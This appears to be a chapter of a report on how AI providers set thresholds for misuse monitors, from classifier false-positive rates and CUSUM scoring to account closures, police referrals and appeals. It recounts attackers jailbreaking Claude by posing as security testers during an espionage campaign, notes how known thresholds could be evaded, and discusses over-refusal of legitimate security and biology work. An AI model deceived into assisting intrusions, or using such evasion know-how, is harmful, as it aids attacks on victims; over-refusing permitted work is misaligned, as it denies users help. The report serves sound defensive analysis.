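The same kind of classifier can refuse almost half of a service's traffic or almost none of it, depending largely on the threshold. Anthropic's first prototype, which Sharma and colleagues tuned to resist attack, would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. They lowered this rate by training better classifiers and recalibrating the thresholds. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then added a low-compute probe that runs on every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

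| Monitor | Measured on | Share flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype, several weapon types | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% |
| Anthropic's improved classifiers, several weapon types | Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
| Anthropic's improved classifiers, chemical weapons only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points above the rate without them |
| Anthropic's 2026 system | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 5.5% escalated, 0.05% refused |
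| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Harmless security prompts | 6.7% (short), 11.5% (multi-turn) |

The 0.38 points come from only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scores live traffic without affecting the answers.

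Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. The paper gives it as a share of all queries, which makes little difference when harmful ones are rare. The comparison with the original system is more misleading, because much of the drop probably came from different thresholds and rules rather than the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system's rate is about 32% lower than that. The new design does resist attacks better, with testers finding 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the rebuilt older system.

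At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the system refuses 500 queries in a million. Even if it caught all 100 harmful queries in that million, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. Refusals are still rare for any one person, since someone who sends 100 queries a month has about a 5% chance of being refused at least once that month, if refusals are independent.

Google's 0.7% false positive rate would be much too high for automatic refusals. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the prompts the probe flagged would be attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies those in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of prompts this way, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error ranges overlap.

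An average false-alarm rate doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry. A provider that publishes only the average over all traffic can report a very low rate even if its monitor interferes with a chemist's work every day.

### Letting evidence accumulate

One flag is weak evidence against a user, but several close together can be strong evidence. The *sequential probability ratio test* is a method for deciding how many are enough. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of a harmless user's requests and 20% of a misuser's. After each request, the provider adds to the user's score the natural logarithm of how much likelier the result is for a misuser than for a harmless user:

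- A flag adds ln(0.20 / 0.01) = 3.0.
- A request without a flag adds ln(0.80 / 0.99) = −0.21.

The provider then chooses its error rates, for instance a 0.1% chance of acting against a harmless user and a 10% chance of clearing a misuser. It acts when the score reaches ln(0.90 / 0.001) = 6.8 and clears the user when the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.999) = −2.3. Two flags in a row bring the score to only 6.0, but a third raises it to 9.0 and triggers action. Three flags are still enough if up to ten unflagged requests come between the first and the third.

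This test ends with a decision, which doesn't suit an account that stays open for years. The provider would clear a new user after 11 unflagged requests, and the user could start misusing the model on the twelfth. Keeping the score running without ever clearing anyone doesn't work well either. After 1,000 requests with ten flags, a harmless user's score would be about −181. Someone who stole that user's key could then make about 440 requests, on average, before the score reached 6.8.

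*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. Good behaviour cancels old flags but doesn't build up credit. With the same numbers, a misuser's score reaches 6.8 after about 17 requests on average, regardless of how long they behaved well before.

A harmless user reaches the threshold about once in 15,000 requests, so a million harmless users who each send ten requests a day would produce about 650 false alarms a day. The 0.1% error rate applied to a single test that ends, whereas CUSUM in effect keeps starting new tests. Raising the threshold to 9.1 would cut false alarms roughly tenfold and delay detecting a misuser by about five requests, which is worthwhile unless the first few requests cause most of the harm.

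### When flags are not independent

These calculations treat each flag as new evidence, which is often wrong. Suppose a student pastes a textbook chapter on nerve agents into a chat and asks three questions about it. The monitor reads the chapter again with each question and flags all three requests, so the score reaches 9.0, although the three flags amount to only one piece of evidence. An agent that automatically resends a failed request causes the same error. To avoid this, the provider can count at most one flag per conversation, or discard near-duplicates, as Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor does before it adds up its highest scores.

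Harmless users also differ in how often they are flagged. With the numbers above, the score tends to rise for anyone whose flag rate exceeds 6.6%. Google's probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless security prompts and 11.5% of multi-turn ones. A security researcher flagged at the higher rate would cross the threshold after fewer than 40 harmless requests on average. A provider could avoid this by comparing such users with others in their profession, but it would have to verify their profession.

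A misuser who is flagged at a rate below 6.6% can go unnoticed for a long time, so the test depends on how well the monitor distinguishes misusers from other users.

Shared accounts also cause false alarms. If a business sends 10,000 harmless requests a day under one key and the provider keeps one score for the whole business, that score will cross the threshold about every day and a half. The provider needs either a separate score for each end user or a threshold that accounts for request volume.

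### OpenAI's rule for repeated requests

OpenAI's published rule for GPT-5 is simpler than a running score. An organisation that "repeatedly" sends high-risk requests gets a warning and usually seven days before it loses access, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many requests that takes. The waiting period gives a business time to find the responsible user, but it also lets a malicious organisation continue during that time unless OpenAI blocks the individual requests.

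OpenAI acts faster against individual end users when a business identifies them with safety identifiers. If it suspects a violation, it may delay the answer while it runs more checks. If it has "high confidence", it blocks the identifier. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to reverse. This justifies a stricter threshold for blocking a user than for delaying an answer. The block also works only if the business stops the same person from opening another account. These rules currently apply to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

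OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar system for models that the company rates High or Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI reviews a customer's activity while their access is suspended, and the customer can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also acts on individual suspicious requests, perhaps because it has less history to review. OpenAI warns that the safeguards are "still being calibrated" and may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

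In June 2026 OpenAI also said on its help site that it could run extra checks on every request from an account, on any subject, if the account had recently sent many requests about cybersecurity or biology that looked risky. The checks stopped when recent activity no longer met the criteria, though new risky requests could extend them. As in CUSUM, old evidence loses its effect. Extra checks are also a fairly mild response to evidence that may be wrong.

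### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A provider that wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% can set the threshold so that the monitor flags 0.1% of a sample of harmless conversations. But the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, and the true rate may be higher. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested methods that allow for this. In their set-up, another model scores the safety of a response or conversation as it unfolds, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They compared four kinds of guarantee:

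| Method | What it guarantees about false alarms |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | The rate stays within the limit on average, over all the samples the provider might have drawn |
| Upper confidence bound | The rate stays within the limit for all but a chosen small share of possible samples |
| E-valuator, "anytime" version | A safe sequence has at most the chosen chance of ever causing an alarm, however long it runs |
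| E-valuator, "PAC" version | The same holds for all but a chosen small share of possible samples, with a less cautious threshold |

*Conformal risk control* gives the rule that is easiest to calculate. With n labelled safe examples, the provider picks the most sensitive threshold for which (number of false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) is within the false-alarm limit. For a limit of 0.1%, the provider needs at least 999 examples, even if the threshold causes no false alarms. With 10,000 examples, the threshold can cause up to nine false alarms. An upper confidence bound is stricter, and for 95% confidence it requires about 3,000 examples with no false alarms.

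The e-valuator methods are related to the sequential probability ratio test. They track how many times more likely the scores so far are for an unsafe sequence than for a safe one, and the anytime version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches one divided by the permitted error rate. For an error rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 1,000. Its natural logarithm is 6.9, close to the 6.8 in the earlier example.

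Schirmer and colleagues tested the methods on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful conversations. A single fixed threshold, set by either of the first two methods, was competitive with the more complicated e-valuators and raised its alarms earlier. In the mathematics test, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. However, the PAC version caught more cases in one of the conversation collections. False alarms mostly stayed within the limits, but the anytime version exceeded them in two settings with one of the models. Its guarantee requires the exact ratio, which has to be estimated in practice.

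The researchers name two limits of the single threshold. First, its accuracy is limited by the quality of the scores. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful conversations in one collection when they used a scoring model trained for it, but less than 80% in the other when they used Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. In the mathematics test, replacing the scoring model with the main model's own confidence, which takes no extra computation, reduced detection from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%. Second, if scores tend to change as a conversation gets longer, a single threshold will be too strict at some points and too loose at others.

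Providers would also need far lower false-positive limits than the 5%, 10% or 30% used in these tests. Those limits are fine for comparing methods, but a service that interrupted 5% of its harmless conversations would lose customers. The guarantee covers the false-positive rate, not precision, so a provider can meet a 0.1% limit and still find that more than nine in ten alarms are false.

Schirmer and colleagues can also apply the first two methods to misses, and they believe no existing tool for monitoring language models does this. The provider needs labelled examples of harm, which are scarce. To guarantee an average miss rate of at most 1%, it needs at least 99 of them, even if the monitor catches every one.

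### New models and products

All four guarantees assume that the sample resembles the traffic the monitor will later process. A new model or product can suddenly make this assumption false.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts that contained whole codebases, often more than 900,000 tokens long. One probe flagged about 1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of long ones. Another missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. A provider that launched a coding agent with thresholds fitted to short chats could therefore block most legitimate requests or miss most attacks, depending on the probe. The provider also has to retrain a probe whenever it replaces the model, because each probe is trained on one model's activations.

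Smaller shifts are harder to notice. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and found that they refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. The error happened to be in the harmless direction. The base rate can also change. If the harmful share of traffic falls to a tenth of its previous level, the precision of an unchanged monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate drops from 8.3% to 0.9%.

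A provider can catch most of these problems by scoring the new product's traffic for a while before acting on the scores, as Anthropic did with its shadow deployment. After launch, the provider can watch the daily flag rate, but a sudden doubling might come from a wave of attacks or from a new group of chemistry students. Someone has to read a random sample of flagged conversations to find out which.

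Adjusting the threshold automatically to keep the flag rate constant would be a mistake, because a tenfold rise in misuse would make the system less sensitive. OpenAI says its criteria may change with new models and with how people use them, and Anthropic says it continually refines its thresholds. Neither publishes a record of the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a fall in reported misuse is due to less misuse or a higher threshold.

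### Whether to publish thresholds

Providers publish error rates and general rules but seldom the exact thresholds for acting against an account. Secrecy makes the thresholds harder to evade. In the example above, someone who knew the threshold could safely stop after two flags in quick succession. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their description of the classifiers "to preserve system security". OpenAI also seems to have become more cautious. In June 2026, its help site explained that many recent risky requests could trigger checks on a whole account. By July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned this. OpenAI may only have wanted a shorter page, but the change removed the information most useful to both attackers and puzzled customers.

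This secrecy hurts honest customers, because a developer who doesn't know what counts as "repeatedly" can't tell whether a product is close to losing access. *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a complaint that the company shuts developers off with "no information flow, no dialog", even when the model had accepted the requests. This is one person's account, but OpenAI's published rules allow for such a case, because they depend on the risk level of requests and not on whether the model refused them.

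Keeping the threshold secret also protects less than it seems to. An attacker with cheap accounts can learn roughly where it lies by watching which accounts get warnings, while an honest business would never risk its only account that way. Some monitors still work when attackers can see a lot, including their own suspicion scores, as in Brown and colleagues' two-month exercise. But the researchers didn't test attackers who couldn't see the scores, so the exercise doesn't show how much secrecy would have added.

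The stronger case is for publishing everything except the trigger values. Customers need to know which kinds of activity count, how long a flag lasts, what warning they will get and how to appeal. They would also benefit from false-positive rates broken down by profession, which a security firm could use to estimate how often its legitimate work would be flagged. Those rates would be of little use to an attacker. Auditors could see the exact thresholds in confidence and check that the provider applies them consistently. A monitor that would fail as soon as an attacker learned one trigger value needs improving even if the values stay secret.

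## Choosing what happens when a threshold is crossed

When a score or count passes its threshold, the provider can respond with anything from a delay of a few seconds to a call to the police. Most flags are wrong when harm is rare, so the provider needs a range of responses, with stronger evidence required for those that are hard to undo.

### From a short delay to a police report

The mildest response is slower service, such as the delay while OpenAI runs extra checks on a suspicious biology or chemistry request. A harmless user loses only a little time, so weak evidence is enough to justify the delay. A refusal denies that user one answer, which they can often get by rephrasing. With *fallback*, the provider answers a flagged request with a less capable model instead of refusing, so a harmless user still gets some help.

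Some warnings are unrelated to misuse. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). OpenAI can safely publish this exact trigger because a teenager who avoids the reminder puts nobody else at risk. Warning someone about misuse is riskier because a real attacker would learn that the provider has noticed.

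ChatGPT also estimates users' ages from signals such as how old the account is and when it is usually used. It limits sensitive material for anyone it estimates to be under 18. Adults can correct a mistake by verifying their age through Persona, an identity-verification service, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*. This restores the full service, but they can't take back the personal data they provided. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

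A temporary suspension ends on its own, but a business that depends on the model may lose customers in the meantime. An account closure lasts unless an appeal succeeds, and the user can also lose access to other services. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, notes that Google's restrictions on Gemini sometimes affect a user's whole Google account.

Companies also warn each other. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. If a company shares a mistaken signal, it can't easily reverse what the others do with it, and one person may lose accounts at several companies. The effects of a mistaken police report are even harder to reverse, because officers may search someone's home before they learn of the mistake.

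The last column of this table is a judgement about what would be reasonable, since providers publish few such standards:

| Response | Can the provider undo a mistake? | How sure should it be? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower service | The delay ends by itself | A weak suspicion is enough |
| Refusal | Yes, the user can ask again | Fairly unsure, if the possible harm is grave |
| Fallback | Yes, the next answer can come from the stronger model | Fairly unsure |
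| Warning | Mostly, but an attacker stays alerted | Moderately sure |
| Identity check | Access returns, but the user has disclosed personal data | Moderately sure |
| Temporary suspension | Access returns, but lost work may not | Misuse is more likely than not |
| Closure | Only if the appeal process works | Very sure, after human review |
| Warning other companies | Only if every recipient corrects its records | Very sure, with evidence the others can check |
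| Report to police | No | Very sure, unless lives are at risk or the law requires a report |

### When a harsher response is worth it

A provider can choose between two responses the same way it weighs misses against false alarms. If p is the probability that the user is a misuser, the harsher response is better when p × (extra harm prevented) exceeds (1 − p) × (extra burden on a harmless user).

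Suppose a misuser would otherwise do 100 units of harm. With these invented figures, the provider needs far more certainty at each step:

| Response | Harm prevented | Cost to a harmless user | Better than the previous response when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Suspending the account | 70 | 20 | 49% |
| Closing the account | 80 | 200 | 95% |

The provider needs to be so certain before closing an account because, in this example, closure prevents only a little more harm than suspension but harms an innocent user ten times as much. The extra benefit is even smaller if misusers can easily open new accounts. If closure prevented only 71 units of harm, the provider would have to be more than 99% sure of misuse.

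The calculation can also favour harsh action on weak evidence. If the possible harm were 100,000 units instead of 100, suspension would be better than refusal at a probability of about 0.1%. This is the argument for acting early against someone who may be planning a biological attack, but it depends on how accurately the provider has estimated the harm.

### Fallback and verified access

Falling back to a weaker model suits requests that could be innocent or dangerous. A developer fixing a fault in a login page still gets an answer that is usually good enough, while an attacker loses the strongest model when it would help most. In Brown and colleagues' test attacks, the weaker model solved none of the hard tasks without the stronger one's help, so a provider might stop such an attack by diverting only its decisive steps to the weaker model. The provider should tell users when it switches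 models, because a programmer who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote a security fix may trust the fix too much.

The fallback model also has to be weak enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cyber operations used models from its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Still, an attacker diverted from Fable to Opus would be using a family of models that has already supported real intrusions.

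Verified access lets approved customers do more than the standard service allows. Since February 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has reduced refusals for verified defenders who analyse malware or reverse-engineer software. A second programme, Daybreak, has two tiers for vetted security teams, and the "Red" tier includes a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own tests, this model completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026). Most of the gap probably comes from refusals rather than a difference in skill.

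Anthropic's verified access for cybersecurity work comes with EFS on Amazon Bedrock, so those customers accept more monitoring in return for fewer restrictions.

Verification helps because it changes the base rate, which is the share of requests that come from attackers. Suppose a monitor flags attackers' requests 100 times as often as defenders' requests. If attackers send one in 100 of all requests about a subject, a flagged request has about a 50% chance of coming from an attacker. If they send only one in 10,000 of the requests from verified customers, the chance is about 1% for a flagged request from that group. The provider could reasonably refuse a flagged request in the first case and answer an identically worded one in the second.

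However, a provider can check a person's identity and employer much more easily than their intentions. Anthropic's report describes a suspected espionage group in which one member had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. That employment history might well satisfy a vetting team. Criminals also target the programmes themselves. Anthropic reports that one group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and that all of them failed.

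Amateurs have the opposite problem, because they may have good intentions but no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak, so an independent researcher can apply honestly and still end up with the 1.5% model.

### OpenAI's steps for child sexual abuse material

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a graduated response to people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT stops the conversation, explains that sexualising children causes harm even when the images are artificial, and refers the person to specialist support. OpenAI then pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a longer suspension, closure or a report to the authorities, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026).

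The 24-hour pause may be less automatic than the news reports suggest. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* cites OpenAI's help pages, which say the company suspends accounts "in some cases" and give no standard length. The person gets an email explaining the suspension and its length. OpenAI separately reviews an account before closing it permanently.

This looks milder than OpenAI's earlier rule. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company said it banned any user who tried to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes the existing rule as a permanent ban for repeated violations.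 OpenAI may be treating people who type a request differently from people who upload an abusive image, although Kumari's account of the new warnings also covers attempts to generate material. The company should say which first offences still lead to a ban and a report.

It makes sense to start with a warning because someone who has just begun to look for such material may stop if they learn that confidential help exists, while a ban alone would send them to another service. OpenAI designed the approach with child-protection organisations including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, whose helpline often gets calls from people referred by AI chatbots. These calls show that some people follow the advice, but not how many go on to offend less. Infobae reports that Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, and results from that trial would be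 better evidence than the calls.

The measures cover personal accounts in ChatGPT's chat and work modes on the web and on phones. They don't yet cover business, education or healthcare workspaces, voice mode, desktop apps or OpenAI's coding agent Codex. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can see the warning, but they have no account for OpenAI to pause. OpenAI's ban on CSAM still applies where the warning or the pause is missing.

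Innocent users may find the process hard to challenge. Users can't reopen a flagged ChatGPT conversation, so they can't reread what they wrote when they appeal. Access isn't restored while OpenAI considers the appeal, and a 24-hour suspension may well end before it decides. Appealing still matters because an uncorrected first violation could make OpenAI's next response harsher.

The same announcement included a classifier that scores images for signs of abuse. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Its precision would therefore be about 1.9 times as high (1/0.52), which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were twice as likely to show abuse. At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence alerts as new abuse material. The other 28% may include known material as well as errors,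 but a 72% confirmation rate is low enough that a person should review the alert before anyone accuses a user of a serious crime.

OpenAI treats developers differently from their users. If someone using a developer's app tries to generate CSAM, OpenAI notifies the developer and lets it ban that person. OpenAI bans the developer only if the problem persists. This is a sensible way to avoid cutting off thousands of harmless people because of one user, but it depends on developers acting promptly and honestly.

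### Two espionage investigations

Anthropic has described two large espionage cases in which it closed accounts after attackers had already broken into organisations.

The first was the attack on about thirty targets through Claude Code, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. This worked for a time, but the attack was so sustained that it eventually triggered detection, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could type.

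The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers had stolen data from some victims, and the evidence suggests they also passed their access on to other teams. The notifications probably mattered as much as the bans, because only the victims could lock the attackers out of their networks.

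An AI agent can do a lot of work in ten days. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a victim's data, and a person then spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. An account that Anthropic found only on the tenth day could have completed 40 such tasks after the first alarm. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers somewhat.

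A provider in this position has to choose between banning each account as soon as it is found and watching the network until it has found them all. Immediate bans show the attackers which accounts the provider has found, but waiting lets them steal more. Anthropic was right to ban early when intrusions were under way. It could have gone further by suspending all plausibly linked accounts on the first day, because a suspension is easy to lift if an account turns out not to be linked.

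Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building prototypes of systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The second case appears in the September 2026 report. Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted roughly 50 organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. They ran groups of AI agents in parallel, and some of the work continued while the operators were away. By the time Anthropic acted, the group had taken students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It had also entered a retailer's live systems and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

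Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. In its report on the case, it doesn't explain what first attracted its attention or how long it took to respond, so outsiders can't tell whether its responses had become faster since 2025. Publishing even two dates, those of the first flag and the last ban, would let them compare cases without helping an attacker much.

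The group kept its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, probably on its own machines. If so, it could resume the campaign with a new account or another company's model. Providers therefore have a practical reason to share what they know. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

Bans and sharing have not stopped distillation. After the February disclosures, Anthropic attributed an even larger campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

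Stolen keys call for a different response, because closing the account would punish the victim. Anthropic's report describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. The provider should cancel the key, contact its owner and help find out how it was stolen. Cancelling a key by mistake is a nuisance, but the owner can create another within minutes.

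### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

Automated systems flagged a Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations that described gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology policy law clinic. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold. The Standard quotes that threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others".

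About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as retold in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so its presentation isn't neutral.

A police spokesman confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Canadian ministers then met OpenAI's representatives, and discussions turned to possible regulation, according to The Gentle Light's *OpenAI's role in Tumbler Ridge case prompts regulatory questions*.

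The ban had little chance of preventing the attack. Closing an account takes a tool away from someone who uses a model to write malware, but a person who describes a shooting to a chatbot doesn't need the chatbot to carry it out. Banning that person doesn't reduce the danger, and it ends conversations that might have revealed a plan as it developed. CIPPIC notes that she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban.

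Whether OpenAI should have called the police is harder to judge. Many people write about gun violence because they are working on a novel, role-playing or describing frightening thoughts that they will never act on. Suppose reviewers confirm 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and five of those users later attack someone. These invented numbers show the effect of two referral rules:

| Rule | Reports a year | Future attackers reported | Reports per attacker | Attackers missed |
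|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every confirmed account | 10,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Report only credible plans | 200 | 2 | 100 | 3 |

Under the first rule, police would question about 2,000 people for every attacker. Some of those people would be in distress, and a visit from armed officers could make things worse. Others would stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it might have persuaded to get help. Police would also get much more information from OpenAI about what people say in private.

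The case for a lower threshold is that the police may have information OpenAI cannot see, such as earlier calls to the same address or a gun in the house. An officer might connect a vague report with that information, so a signal too weak for OpenAI to act on could be strong enough for the police. The police can also send a mental-health worker instead of a patrol car, if such services exist locally.

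Knowing how this case ended makes the June decision look easier than it was. A fair judgment of the threshold would require knowing how many other accounts the same staff debated and how many of those users did nothing. Still, "credible or imminent" is a poor rule if staff apply it as though a plan must be both. A plan can be credible months before it is imminent, and someone could intervene during those months. The wording The Standard quotes would cover such a plan.

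OpenAI could also have used a response between a ban and a police report. Where serious violence is possible, a provider could get a second opinion from an outside threat assessment specialist without sharing the person's name. It could also look for new accounts by the same person. OpenAI said in a 2025 post on child exploitation that its investigators already watch for banned users who return to commit abuse. If someone banned for violent conversations returns, that is new evidence, and the provider should reconsider referring the person to the police.

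US law requires providers to report CSAM, so staff have much less to decide. Lawmakers could impose a similar duty for threats of violence, but a violent conversation, unlike an abusive image, usually isn't itself evidence of a crime. A broad duty with heavy penalties would encourage providers to report almost everything to protect themselves, as in the first row of the table.

### Wrongful closures and appeals

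On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who goes by log4j. Two days earlier, he had published findings from taking control of his own Samsung television to see what data it collected. OpenAI's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and a link to appeal. He said he lost about $500, CafeF reports.

He denies using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit weaknesses, and says he only took software apart on his own machine. ETV Bharat's *Samsung TV Software May Track What You Watch And Capture Audio* (2026) reports that he suspects an early automated filter caused the closure. Kiến Thức reports that by 28 October OpenAI hadn't confirmed which activity led to the closure, so OpenAI may have had evidence he didn't mention.

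Comments by OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni partly support the researcher. Gogineni wrote on X that people shouldn't lose their accounts just for taking devices' software apart. He called the restrictions largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. If he is right, OpenAI applied one of its most severe responses at a threshold suited to a much milder one. A refusal or temporary suspension would have given OpenAI time to ask what the researcher was doing.

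Another user said OpenAI rejected an appeal within an hour with a standard letter, while a third said the company reopened an account about 20 minutes after repeated appeals. CafeF couldn't verify these accounts, and notes that OpenAI hasn't published figures on similar closures. The providers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also haven't published a common deadline for deciding appeals.

Appeal figures would help, but they can misstate how often a provider closes accounts wrongly. Suppose a provider closes 1,000 accounts, 300 of them wrongly. Of the innocent users, 100 appeal and 80 get their accounts back. Another 100 appeals come from people who did break the rules, and all fail. The provider could report that it reinstated 8% of closed accounts or that 40% of appeals succeeded, although 30% of the closures were wrong. Many innocent people never appeal because they don't expect it to work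 or have already moved to another service. It would be better to have reviewers recheck a random sample of closures, including those nobody appealed, without knowing the first decision.

Even without such figures, a provider can make appeals fairer. It can name the kind of activity that led to the closure. One user asked OpenAI to do this by clarifying whether people may analyse their own devices with standard access or need Daybreak. A provider can also let users download their data after their accounts are closed. At present, Kiến Thức advises users to make regular backups while their accounts work. The site also warns against opening a new account to get around a ban, because this may break the rules and harm the appeal. An innocent person who does this will also look like the returning misusers that investigators search for.

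Warnings and refusals can disrupt legitimate security work well before a provider closes any account. Claude Code users have reported both when trying to turn a compiled program back into readable code. Defenders do this to learn what a suspicious program does, and attackers do it to look for weaknesses. The code may be identical in both cases, so the monitor has to rely on the surrounding conversation, which users can fake.

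Biological research that could help someone make a weapon can also help someone develop a vaccine. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. The possible harm justifies refusing requests on weaker evidence than in most fields, but it doesn't make a refused scientist more likely to be guilty. Laboratories need a quick way to prove what they are working on. A provider that announces how many dangerous projects it blocked should also estimate how many legitimate ones it interrupted.

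Some security professionals are already looking for alternatives. Matt Brown, a consultant who has run into similar restrictions, told IBTimes UK that they made him more inclined to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in his propane tank monitor. When a defender switches, the provider loses a customer and sees less of how defenders work, which it needs to know to tell them apart from attackers.

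## Measuring how often a model misbehaves and deciding when to withdraw it

When the fault lies in the model rather than its users, the provider has to find out how often the model misbehaves and decide whether that is often enough to withdraw it. To do this, it needs to know the *prevalence* of a given harm, which is the estimated share of all conversations or users affected by it.

Counting flags is a poor way to estimate prevalence. Most flags are wrong when harm is rare, and the count rises whenever the provider lowers a threshold, even if the model hasn't changed.

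### Estimating a rate from a sample

The basic method is to draw conversations at random, label each one and calculate the harmful share. If reviewers read 6,000 of a million conversations and find 19 harmful ones, the estimate is 0.32%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19% to 0.49%, or 1,900 to 4,900 harmful conversations in the million. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples.

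A *stratified* sample gives a better estimate for the same amount of reviewing. Suppose a monitor has flagged 10,000 of the million conversations. Reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and find 300 harmful ones, then read 5,000 unflagged conversations and find one. Scaling each result up to its full group gives 3,000 + 198 = 3,198 harmful conversations, with an interval of roughly 2,900 to 4,100. The unflagged sample also lets reviewers estimate the monitor's recall on live traffic. Here it is 94%, but a second harmful case among the 5,000 would have lowered it to 88%.

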